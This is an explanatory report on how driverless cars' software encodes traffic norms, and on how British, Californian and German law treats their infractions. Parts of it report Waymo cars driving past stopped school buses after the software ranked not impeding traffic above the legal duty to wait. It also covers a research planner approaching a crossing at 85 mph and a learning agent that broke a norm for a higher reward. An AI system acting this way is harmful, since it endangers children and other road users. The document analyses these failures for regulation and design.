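| Situation | Company's model alone | Law's model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| On duty in an ordinary street, no car park nearby | No violation | Violation | No violation |
| The same, with 10 free spaces in a car park 40 metres away | No violation | Violation | Violation |
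| The same, with 9 free spaces | No violation | Violation | No violation |
| On duty on a highway, no car park nearby | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Off duty in an ordinary street | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The law's model contains no exception for taxis, so every stop is illegal under that model alone. The exception comes from the company and applies unless the law's model rules it out. This is a strange way to divide the rules, because a real company can't exempt itself from traffic law. In Texas, the exception for passengers is part of the statute. The designer could move the taxi exception into the law's model without changing the combined verdicts, but an investigator checking whose rule had allowed a stop would then get a different answer.

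Both models also receive "stop" as a fact. They can differ about excuses, but not about whether the halt was a stop, a pick-up or parking. Because the judge gives one verdict for each norm, the learning agent is never told when a halt was acceptable to the company but not under the law.

When two arguments attack each other and neither defeats the other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking doesn't decide it, the judge treats the norm as defeated and records no violation. A missing priority therefore favours the taxi, much as it could in GRACE.

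The taxi needs the models only while it is learning. The company can then remove them from the car, which keeps its confidential rules private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. But because the taxi then drives without checking any rules, it must be retrained for each new norm or exception.

### The four taxi worlds

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO with a simulated taxi in a grid of ten by ten tiles, each of which is road, pavement or wall. Each turn, the taxi chooses a direction and a speed and loses one point, or half a point if it drives fast. It earns 100 points for taking a passenger to a building. One passenger is waiting on the road. The taxi can pick up another passenger at a parking spot, but loses five points for the time that passenger needs to get there.

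Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. A day lasts 60 turns. The taxi is off duty for the first ten and the last twenty, and the company's excuse for stopping doesn't apply then. In the evening, the company's model excuses speeding if a passenger is on board, but the law's model cancels that excuse in the city.

There were two kinds of agent. The strict one always minimised violations, while the tolerant one used a margin.

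| World | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | 77 points, where the most possible without a violation is 79 |
| Taxi-B | Turns cost nothing until the taxi has a passenger, and a pick-up earns up to 50 points | 140.5 points, the most possible without a violation |
| Taxi-C | An operator sometimes enforces the speeding norm even when an excuse applies | The taxi learned to obey the operator |
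| Taxi-D | A pavement tile offers a short cut | The strict agent kept off the pavement, and the tolerant agent committed one violation for a higher reward |

Training in Taxi-A and Taxi-B took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary computer. The taxi missed two points in Taxi-A because it could read the time only in blocks of five turns. It couldn't tell when its shift was about to start, so it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

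In Taxi-B, the average reward fell early in training, while the taxi was learning to ignore the passenger on the road. The reward rose again once the taxi found the passenger at the parking spot. More generally, a learning agent may drift towards situations where a norm does not apply.

The experiments show that an agent can learn to act on verdicts that depend on two models. Alcaraz varied how the agent chose its actions but kept both models throughout, so the experiments don't measure what the second model adds. Training one taxi with only the company's model and another with only the law's would have shown how much their driving differs.

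### A full line and a siren

The other simulations also deal with a movement that one rule forbids and another requires, but they don't give the company a model of its own. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) describes an agent that estimates hidden facts about its surroundings and picks the plan most likely to bring the observations it prefers. The legal situation is one of these hidden facts, so the agent's preferences can change with it.

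A simulated car in the left lane must decide whether to cross into the right lane. The first layer of legal context is the centre line, which forbids crossing if it is solid and allows it if it is dashed. The second is a siren, which signals that the car should make way for an emergency vehicle. The car has an 87.5 per cent chance of hearing a siren in an emergency and a 12.5 per cent chance otherwise. It initially assigns a 12.5 per cent probability to an emergency. By Bayes' rule, hearing the siren once raises that probability to 50 per cent.

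The designers gave the car a mild preference for reaching the right lane, a much stronger one in an emergency, and a constant dislike of being honked at. Other drivers honk only if it crosses a full line. The car made ten decisions in each of seven conditions:

| Centre line | Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Stayed in its lane |
| Full | Yes | Crossed, despite the honking |
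| Dashed | No | Crossed |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed, with growing confidence |
| Full, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed |
| Full, then dashed | Yes | Crossed the full line quickly, despite the honking |
| Full, then dashed | Starts partway through | Much the same, but remained cautious slightly longer |

The car did what most people would want in all seven cases. But the full line influences it only because other drivers honk. Constant and colleagues gave it no preference about the line itself, so without the honking it would have no reason to stay in its lane and would presumably cross a full line as readily as a dashed one. That would make it a poor driver on an empty road, where no one would honk.

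When the siren is on, steering across the solid line counts as yielding to an emergency vehicle. The simulation also doesn't reclassify the movement this way, and stores only a stronger preference for the other lane. This is enough to steer the car, but a police officer couldn't tell from a log of its preferences which legal duty the car was carrying out.

Constant and colleagues describe their model as a module for one task. They set its preferences by hand and suggest that a later version could learn them from how often local people do things such as crossing the road on a red light. The agent would then learn local custom, which may differ from the law.

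### Penalties for breaking rules

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025), a simulated car plans routes between fourteen locations under eleven rules, seven of which carry a penalty of one to three points if broken. In non-emergency mode, the car minimises penalty points first and then time. In emergency mode, it minimises time first. The people who control the car choose the mode.

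For one trip, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points. The car enters a street marked "Do not enter" and speeds on all four stretches of road, reaching 85 mph in a 25 mph zone on one of them. The non-emergency plan takes 67 units and incurs no penalty points. The car takes another route and waits for a stopped school bus, a situation that led to a recall of real driverless cars.

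The rules mix law with custom. On roads with limits under 55 mph, the car may exceed the limit by up to 5 mph without penalty, which Tummala and Inclezan call a cultural norm. The program defines speeding only by this norm, so a plan with a penalty of zero can still be unlawful, such as one in which the car drives at 49 mph in a 45 mph zone.

Tummala and Inclezan add a hard constraint that rules out any plan in which the car fails to stop for pedestrians or a school bus. In one emergency, an older planner that ignored the rules drove through a crossing with people on it. The new planner stops at the crossing, but approaches it at 85 miles an hour in a 25 zone. It treats failing to stop as a danger to people, but speeding only as a three-point offence, even when people are ahead. Most drivers would call that approach dangerous too, so how the planner categorizes an offence matters more here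 than how many points it carries.

The computation is also slow for driving. Planning usually took 4 or 5 seconds when the car could choose from six speeds, and 12 to 19 seconds with eleven. An improved version cut this to roughly 2.5 to 6 seconds, which may be acceptable for choosing a route, but not for deciding whether to brake.

### What the law leaves to the manufacturer

Another approach is to let the manufacturer decide only what the law and public values leave open. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) does this in a system meant to help designers justify their decisions. Each norm in the system belongs to a legal or ethical principle, and the principles are ranked. When norms conflict, the program applies this ranking first and uses the manufacturer's preference only if the ranking can't settle the conflict.

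In Yu and Lu's example, a car with a passenger meets a dog on the road. Braking hard could injure the passenger. The car could instead swerve into a tree, which would damage the car, or into a street lamp, which would damage the lamp. They stipulate that hitting the tree wouldn't endanger the passenger. The passenger's safety ranks above the dog's, so the car may not brake hard. The dog's life ranks above property, so the car should swerve. Neither principle determines whether it should hit the tree or the lamp, so the manufacturer may choose. It picks the tree, perhaps because damaging public property causes more trouble and an insurer will pay for the car.

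The program's explanation lists the norms and principles behind the first two decisions, but the manufacturer doesn't have to give a detailed reason for the last. This is more transparent than a design in which missing priorities favour the company without anyone saying so.

But the program can find only the limits that somebody has encoded. If the city protects its street trees and the designer leaves that rule out, the program will treat the choice between tree and lamp as open, and the manufacturer will appear to have a freedom that the law doesn't give it. The company that writes the rules benefits from such omissions, so somebody else should check the rules.

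Yu and Lu's other example depends on a constitutive rule. They imagine a future law under which the only passenger in a driverless car has a driver's responsibilities. The passenger must then stay sober, because drivers must. Without the rule, the passenger may drink, and the manufacturer's preferences don't affect this.

### Facts and categories supplied by hand

In all these programs, the designer decides which facts exist and what they count as. This makes the programs useful for finding gaps in a set of rules, because the designer can change one fact or remove one model, keep everything else the same, and see which verdicts change, as with the ninth and tenth free parking spaces. On a real street, too many things change at once to isolate the effect of one change.

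The reasoning can be fast. Alcaraz's program took an average of six milliseconds to work out which arguments can be accepted in a network of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. Getting the facts is harder. Alcaraz suggests that simple formulas could extract some of them and an image classifier or a language model could extract others, which would take more computation. The grid worlds didn't test this because their program already had the location of everything.

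Errors about the facts would add up. The verdict on a stop in the road depends on whether the taxi has stopped, whether it is on a road, whether that road is a highway, whether the taxi is on duty and whether there is parking nearby. If the car gets each of these right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 90 per cent of the time. Not every error would change the verdict, but a taxi that learned from wrong verdicts could develop bad habits.

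The designer also defines the categories. In Alcaraz's worked example, "parking nearby" means 40 metres and ten free spaces, but in the grid it means a distance of less than four. Neither definition comes from a statute. Alcaraz also proposes an algorithm that learns the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour, which would mean writing fewer by hand. But it would find the exceptions that people make in practice, and only a legislature, a regulator or a court can decide which of those a company is entitled to.

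## What statutes and regulators say a driverless car has done

Legislators wrote most traffic offences with a human driver in mind. *Automated Vehicles*, a set of background papers from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which review the law in Great Britain, lists 71 road traffic offences. Some apply only to a person who drives, while others apply to anyone who "uses" a vehicle or is "in charge" of it. The pattern can look arbitrary, since only a driver can be guilty of going through a red light but a user may be guilty of going the wrong way down a one-way street. The commissions thought a court would be unlikely to treat someone who summons a driverless car with an app as its user, at least for the duties to insure and maintain it. If that car ran a red light, the police would struggle to find anyone to charge.

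### Britain's imaginary driver

Under section 44 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle commits a *traffic infraction* if, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, it does anything that would be an offence if an individual were in control of it. The definition also covers anything that would make a person liable to a penalty charge, the civil charge that British councils use for many parking breaches. The section was not yet in force in July 2026.

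This is a constitutive rule in Searle's form, with the vehicle's movement as X, the infraction as Y and the engaged feature as part of C. It also reduces the number of rules needed, as Ross described, because one definition connects all the existing offences to a new set of consequences. The exceptions to those offences still apply. A human driver in Britain may cross a solid white line to pass a broken-down van if the road is clear, so a driverless car that does the same commits no infraction.

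Whether a feature is engaged depends on the vehicle's authorisation, which must specify how the feature switches on and off. The authorisation can therefore affect whether the empty taxi at the kerb commits an infraction, even if its position and the parking rule are the same. If the feature stays engaged until a person takes over, the taxi commits an infraction by overstaying in a restricted bay. If the feature disengages once the taxi has stopped and powered down, the hours it then spends there may fall outside the definition of an infraction, though its owner could still receive a penalty charge.

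The method works less well for duties that assume a driver with eyes, ears and a voice. Police can wave down a human driver, and the Act lets them direct a driverless car to stop through a suitable communication protocol. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare a car that does not comply to a human who fails to observe a signal. California turns a driver's duty to give a name and address after a crash into an equipment requirement. A car that needs no driver must be able to display or transfer its owner's or operator's details.

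### Who answers for an infraction

For each authorised vehicle, the Act makes one company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, responsible for how the vehicle drives. After an infraction, the UK transport minister can order changes that make similar infractions less likely, order the company to make up for any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users, or impose a financial penalty. The minister can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. To use these powers, the minister only has to be satisfied that an infraction took place, so no court has to convict anyone first, although the company can appeal.

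A driverless taxi also has a licensed operator, which deals with problems during the journey. The notices and penalties don't apply to the self-driving entity if the operator's failure to meet its own licensing requirements "wholly caused" the infraction. Suppose the operator neglects its duty to keep the cameras clean and the taxi runs a red light. If the dirty lens was the only cause, the minister can pursue only the operator. If the software should have detected the dirt and prevented the taxi from setting off, the operator's failure didn't wholly cause the infraction, and the minister can pursue both companies.

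Some cars will need a person in the driving seat who can take over, called the *user-in-charge*. That person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car stops itself in a bad place, only the company can be held responsible while the person stays in the seat. But if the person chooses to get out and leave the car there, the immunity doesn't cover an offence that arises from where it stopped, and the person can be held responsible too.

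A car's infraction can also be part of someone else's offence. In England and Wales, a person who dangerously interferes with a road or its signs commits a new, more serious offence if this causes an authorised car to commit an infraction that kills or seriously injures someone.

Before authorising a vehicle, the minister has to decide whether it can travel "legally", which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing an infraction. Even at a low risk, a large fleet will commit infractions often. If each car commits one every 20,000 miles, a thousand cars that each drive 150 miles a day will commit seven or eight a day. The minister can suspend the authorisation over any one of them but doesn't have to, so the effect on the fleet will depend on how the minister uses that discretion.

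### Offences that depend on a state of mind

Many offences about how a vehicle behaves on the road, such as speeding, are strict, meaning that the driver's state of mind is irrelevant. For these, the imaginary driver is only a formality. Other offences require knowledge, intention or carelessness, and for them section 44 adds that "nothing can be proved about the mental state of the notional individual".

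The explanatory notes call this rule self-explanatory, but its effect depends on who would have had to prove what:

| What the offence depends on | Result for a driverless car |
|---|---|
| The movement alone | An infraction whenever the movement occurs |
| Driving below the standard of a careful driver | An infraction if the car's driving falls below it |
| Knowledge or intention that a prosecutor must prove | No infraction |
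| Ignorance that a driver could prove as a defence | An infraction, because the defence is unavailable |

Suppose a driverless car brushes against a parked motorcycle and drives on. If the law required a prosecutor to prove that the driver knew about the collision, the car would commit no infraction, even if its log recorded the impact. If the law instead excused drivers who could prove they hadn't noticed, the car would commit an infraction, even if its sensors had registered nothing. The result now depends on who has the burden of proof, though whoever drafted the original offence probably gave this difference no thought.

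Carelessness is easier to transfer because British courts judge it by observable conduct. Dangerous driving, for example, is driving that falls far below what a competent and careful driver would do, where the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The court normally also considers anything the accused knew. A human who sets off knowing that the brakes are failing can be guilty on that basis, even though no onlooker could tell. Section 44 removes this part of the test, so a warning in the car's diagnostic log would not count as the imaginary driver's knowledge. Investigators can still demand the log, since the Act lets them ask how and why an infraction happened.

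The comparison also depends on what the imaginary driver can see. Suppose a van hides a child from the taxi's front seats, and another car in the fleet has just reported the child's position. A careful human driving the taxi might reasonably have passed the van at 30 miles an hour. On the most natural reading, the taxi may do the same, even though it has information that a human driver would not have.

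Where the Act does require a guilty mind, the requirement applies to people inside the company. It is an offence to withhold safety information that the regulator has required, or to give false information, unless the company took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consented to or connived in the offence are also guilty. It seems better to look for knowledge in the company than in the car's software, because an engineer can know that the cars misread temporary signs and decide not to mention it, and courts have long experience of judging such conduct.

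Under the Act, a car that deliberately runs a stop sign, as Sartor and Wyner's code allows, commits the same infraction as one that runs it because its camera missed the sign. Whether a violation was deliberate or caused by a sensor error can affect only what the minister does next.

### Police notices and permits in California

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, lets police send their complaint about a driverless car to the company, without designating anyone or anything as the car's driver. Until then, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, driverless cars had disobeyed the rules of the road without penalty.

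In California, an officer who sees an apparent violation by a car with its self-driving system engaged can issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. The notice must state the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 38752*). Officers have had this power since 1 July 2026, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The rest of the section requires the manufacturer to pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*). The section sets no fine, and a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

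The manufacturer may contest "the nature or occurrence" of the alleged violation. If a company says its taxi was never in the bus lane, it is disputing the occurrence, which is a brute fact that its recordings might settle. If it accepts that the taxi was in the lane but says it was lawfully letting a passenger out, it is disputing the nature of the event, or what being in the lane counted as.

It isn't entirely clear which violations the notices cover. Section 38752 refers to any violation of the Vehicle Code or of a local traffic ordinance made under it, which could include stopping in a bad place, but the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) mentions only moving violations. Section 38752 also has no counterpart to the British assumption about mental states. Reckless driving in California means driving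 with "willful or wanton disregard" for safety, so an officer who put reckless driving on a notice would be alleging an attitude the car may not be able to have.

The DMV has stronger powers over permits. To deploy its cars, a manufacturer must certify that the driving system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the manufacturer to update the software by the date any change in those laws takes effect. If problems arise, the DMV can shrink the fleet, limit its area or hours, or require a person on board.

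The exception is fairly narrow. Swerving over a solid line to avoid a cyclist enhances safety, but crossing it to pass a broken-down van mostly saves time, because the car would be safe where it was. If the code forbids crossing there, the certification seems to commit the manufacturer to building a car that waits behind the van.

Some of the new duties have no equivalent for human drivers. When an emergency official marks out an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This rule could not have come from asking what a human driver would be liable for, because no official can redirect hundreds of human drivers with one message to their employer.

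The department has also changed which events companies must report. Under the old testing rules, a company reported every *disengagement*, meaning any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This should remove many uninformative reports, but the company must now judge from its own data whether the system had degraded, which is harder to establish than whether a test driver grabbed the wheel.

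### Asking permission in Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas, deals with a likely violation before it happens. Section 1e requires the car to follow the traffic rules for drivers by itself. If it could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. The car then sends proposed manoeuvres and data about the situation to the *technical supervisor*, a person who need not be in the car.

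Under section 1f, the supervisor may approve a proposed manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it wouldn't endanger road safety. A car stuck behind the broken-down van at a solid line would stop, propose crossing the line and wait for an answer. The supervisor can also prescribe a manoeuvre, but the car has to check it and refuse it if it would endanger people.

These provisions test whether the manoeuvre is dangerous but don't state whether approval makes it lawful. The supervisor can presumably approve some manoeuvres that would otherwise be unlawful, since the car wouldn't need approval for lawful ones. Approval may lift the prohibition, as a police officer's signal does. Or crossing the line may remain a violation, but one for which a responsible person has accepted the reasons. Developers of a program that records the event need to know which reading is right, because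 only under the second would the event add to the fleet's count of violations.

The German rule depends on the car recognising when every lawful way forward is closed, so the car needs the kind of encoded traffic law that researchers have found hard to write. If its definition of an unlawful crossing is too broad, it will stop and ask for help when it could have driven on, and the supervisor will see the mistake every time. If the definition is too narrow, the car will break the law without sending a request that would alert the supervisor.

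Stopping can also cause problems, as it did when the cars stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic lights. German law partly addresses this by defining the minimal risk condition as one that gives other people the greatest possible safety, with due regard to the traffic situation. A car that stops in a fast lane when it could have reached the hard shoulder would hardly satisfy that definition.

### Offence, defect and feature

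In the United States, the states write traffic law, while a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees recalls. Suppose a developer designs a driverless car to roll through an all-way stop at 5 miles an hour when it detects nobody nearby. Tesla included a similar function in its driver-assistance software until 2022, when it issued a recall to remove it. The driverless car's movement now has three classifications:

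| Classification | Test | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offence | Did the car break the state's rule on stop signs? | In California, an officer alleges it and the manufacturer may contest it | A notice, which goes to the DMV |
| Safety defect | Does the car's design or performance create an unreasonable risk to safety? | The manufacturer, or NHTSA after investigating | A recall and a free remedy, often a software update |
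| Intended feature | Did the car do what its designers specified? | The manufacturer | Nothing, until the manufacturer or a regulator objects |

Under recall law, software is defective if it poses an unreasonable risk, even if it does exactly what its designers wanted. Traffic law and recall law can also classify the same behaviour differently. A taxi that stops for eight seconds under a no-stopping sign may commit an offence without posing an unreasonable risk. A car that brakes violently for plastic bags may cause enough rear-end collisions to need a recall, even if it breaks no specific traffic rule.

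An officer needs to see only one car make one illegal movement to issue a notice. A defect is something the cars have in common, so calling the rolling stop a defect affects every car with that software. In California, the federal defect label also has consequences under state law that a police notice does not automatically have. A manufacturer must send the DMV a copy of its defect report the day it files with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend deployment of any car with an open recall on its driving system.

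The third label can also put the developer's permit at risk, because the DMV can suspend a permit over incorrect or misleading information in the application. Rolling through an empty junction saves a few seconds and makes nobody safer, so a developer who designed the car to do it could not honestly certify that the system was designed to obey the Vehicle Code. If the same movement came from a bug, the certification might still have been true when the company signed it.

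The manufacturer usually decides first whether something is a defect, so it has some incentive to describe a correction as an ordinary improvement. NHTSA can overrule that description, but only if it learns about the behaviour. The police notices carry no fine, but they are still useful because they give a regulator a record that doesn't come from the company.

### Traffic law alone, or a separate standard

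Regulators could judge driverless cars by traffic law alone. Everyone on the road already has to know that law, and legislatures made it in public. Pedestrians and other drivers can predict what a car will do if its duties are the same as theirs, and the company gets no say in what counts as acceptable. A single violation is also fairly easy to establish, whereas a general standard such as "safe enough" gives companies and ministers more room to argue for the result they want.

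Traffic law has never fully described good driving, and it punishes individual acts, whereas a software flaw recurs across a fleet. The British Act therefore requires a vehicle to travel "safely" as well as "legally". The safety test refers to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft for comment, *Automated Vehicles* (2026). One of its ten principles is obeying traffic law and the Highway Code. The others include anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable people. The department chose the "careful and competent" level rather than a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this too modest for machines that don't get tired or drunk. Others feared that a higher bar would delay cars that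 could already save lives, and companies objected that nobody had defined it.

The new UN rules on automated driving, which should take effect in early 2027, use the same comparison with a "competent and careful human driver". They also require the company to have a safety management system, present a structured argument that the driving system is safe, and monitor the system once it is on the road.

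The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British fleets will at first be too small to produce statistically reliable figures, which would also arrive only after the minister had authorised the cars. The department prefers to test behaviour, much as a driving examiner does. The Dutch vehicle authority uses a more exact comparison for automated lane keeping and asks for the skill of a driver who could enter the training programme for driving examiners.

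A separate standard is useful because a car could obey every rule and still be unsafe around the child behind the van. It works best as an addition to traffic law, since "careful and competent" is too vague for an officer at the roadside to judge whether a particular turn was acceptable. The draft principles aren't ranked, so they leave open what a car should do when obeying a rule conflicts with avoiding harm.

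They do take a position on local custom. When a company uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". Someone who speeds because everybody else does is therefore a poor model. If British drivers break rules as often as the German motorway drivers in Maierhofer and colleagues' recordings, the standard excludes most of the drivers the car will share the road with.

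## The record of deployed systems

Driverless cars on American roads have broken traffic rules, and their developers have had to explain some of these violations to regulators. The explanations often show whether a car missed a fact, misclassified a situation or ranked two rules in the wrong order. The fullest record concerns how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

### Waiting for a school bus or blocking it

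On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus that was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side, and the front bar that keeps children away from the bumper. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and turned left again to drive past its whole left side.

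NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, later recorded 19 of them. In one case, according to a district letter quoted in The Robot Report, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was "still in the road".

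The rule in Texas is short. Under section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a driver approaching a school bus that has stopped for a student and is showing its signals must stop before reaching it. The driver may not proceed until one of these things happens:

- the bus starts moving again
- the bus driver signals the other driver to proceed
- the bus's signals go off

A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. A court can also suspend a repeat offender's driving licence, but a self-driving taxi doesn't have one.

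A programmer could still get this rule wrong. The section's title is "Passing a School Bus", but the chapter defines passing as overtaking a vehicle that is moving in the same direction. The bus in this rule has stopped, and the car may be coming the other way. Software that searched for a "pass" in the defined sense would therefore never find the offence. The relevant action type is proceeding. The rule applies to drivers approaching "from either direction", which also leaves some doubt about whether it covers a car that comes out of a side street, as the one in Atlanta did.

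Waymo explained the fault in the recall report it submitted on 10 December 2025, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its driving system has features that keep a car from impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Sometimes, while a car was yielding to a school bus, the software calculated that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

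The features were older than the fault, which appeared only after Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo creates the software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then proceeds |
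| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the cause |
| 30 October | A company safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. It owned all the cars, so by the time it filed the report it had nothing left to repair and no customers to notify.

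The same movement, pulling away while the stop arm is out, had a different name in each setting:

| | Texas law | Waymo's software before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| What staying still counts as | Waiting, as the law requires | Possibly impeding a priority vehicle |
| What moving off counts as | Proceeding too early | Ceasing to impede |
| What the classification depends on | The bus's motion, its driver's signal and its lights | A prediction of what the bus or another vehicle will do next |
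| Result | An offence | The preferred action |

The company's category has some basis, since a car that has stopped near a bus can be in its way, and Texas law lets the bus driver wave the car on. The law similarly requires a driver on the tracks in front of a streetcar to move off after the streetcar's operator signals. In both cases a person in the larger vehicle decides that someone is blocking it, whereas Waymo's software made that decision for the bus driver, based on a prediction.

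Waymo could have repaired the fault in several places. Restoring the old prediction method would have removed the trigger, but the ranking would still have been wrong, and a later release might have triggered the fault again. A narrower definition of "impeding" could have excluded any school bus with its stop arm out, because such a bus isn't trying to leave. But this wouldn't have covered the other priority vehicles. If a city bus is stuck behind a taxi that is waiting for a school bus, the taxi is in the city bus's way, and the law still requires the taxi to stay. Even when an ambulance approaches, drivers in Texas have to pull over to the right-hand edge and stop, and that duty doesn't permit them to drive past a school bus.

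Waymo changed its software so that it no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus with its signals on. This is the right thing to fix, because the change works even when the prediction is wrong or the car really is blocking someone. It still depends on the software recognising that the bus's signals are on.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

Eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

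At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights on and two stop arms out. The weather was clear and dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went past. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

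The street has a left-turn lane in the middle. In Texas, drivers don't have to stop for a school bus on a separate roadway, but a left-turn lane alone doesn't make two roadways separate, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

The car's question called for a classification that combined several facts, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent gave that answer. A better design might send the agent questions about brute facts, such as whether the red lights are flashing and whether an arm is out, and have the car apply the legal rule to the answers. An agent could still misread the picture, but the log would record which fact they got wrong.

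The car also relied heavily on the answer. Suppose its software had put the probability that the signals were on at 95 per cent, and that remote staff answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals would be on in 950, and staff would wrongly answer "No" in 19 of them. Staff would rightly answer "No" in 49 of the other 50. So 19 of the 68 "No" answers, or 28 per cent, would send a car past a bus that was loading children. These figures are invented, and the car's real estimate may have been much lower. But another half-minute's wait is such a small delay that a single "No" shouldn't have been enough unless the software's estimate already left serious doubt that the signals were on.

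People drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that its update made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. The human drivers on East Oltorf Street that morning would not have set a high standard, and a car that learned local custom from the traffic around it would have learned to pass the bus.

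The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving. The company refused, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. A pause would have removed most of the encounters without requiring better categories in the software, though families and school staff would have lost the service at those hours.

The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation and hasn't yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

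In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

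NHTSA hasn't explained the later incidents, and a query isn't a finding that the remedy failed. The 12 January incident is consistent with the remedy working as Waymo designed it. The car stayed where it was until it received the wrong answer, and no ranking of rules could have helped once the software treated the signals as off. If many of the later incidents were like this, Waymo needs to improve how its cars and staff recognise active signals. If they were like those of the previous autumn, the new ranking doesn't work as described.

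### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's next recall of this kind involved construction zones, where a row of cones can close a freeway lane to all cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 driving systems and describes two groups of events.

The first group happened in Phoenix, with one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures.

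On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing the adjacent lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding the construction zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The report doesn't specify which reason applies to which car.

Traffic cones, like painted lines, close a lane only because drivers accept that they do. A car can drive between the cones without touching anything, so a program that checked its path only for collisions would allow it.

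The ranking is harder to repair here than with the school bus. A driver should almost never enter a closed lane to get away from a slow lorry, but might be right to do so to avoid a pile-up if that lane is clear, so ranking every closure above every hazard would also be a mistake. The designer has to divide hazards into kinds, much as nuTonomy's designers divided collisions by fault, and rank the closure above only some of them. Waymo says its software will "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones over other hazards, but does not say which ones.

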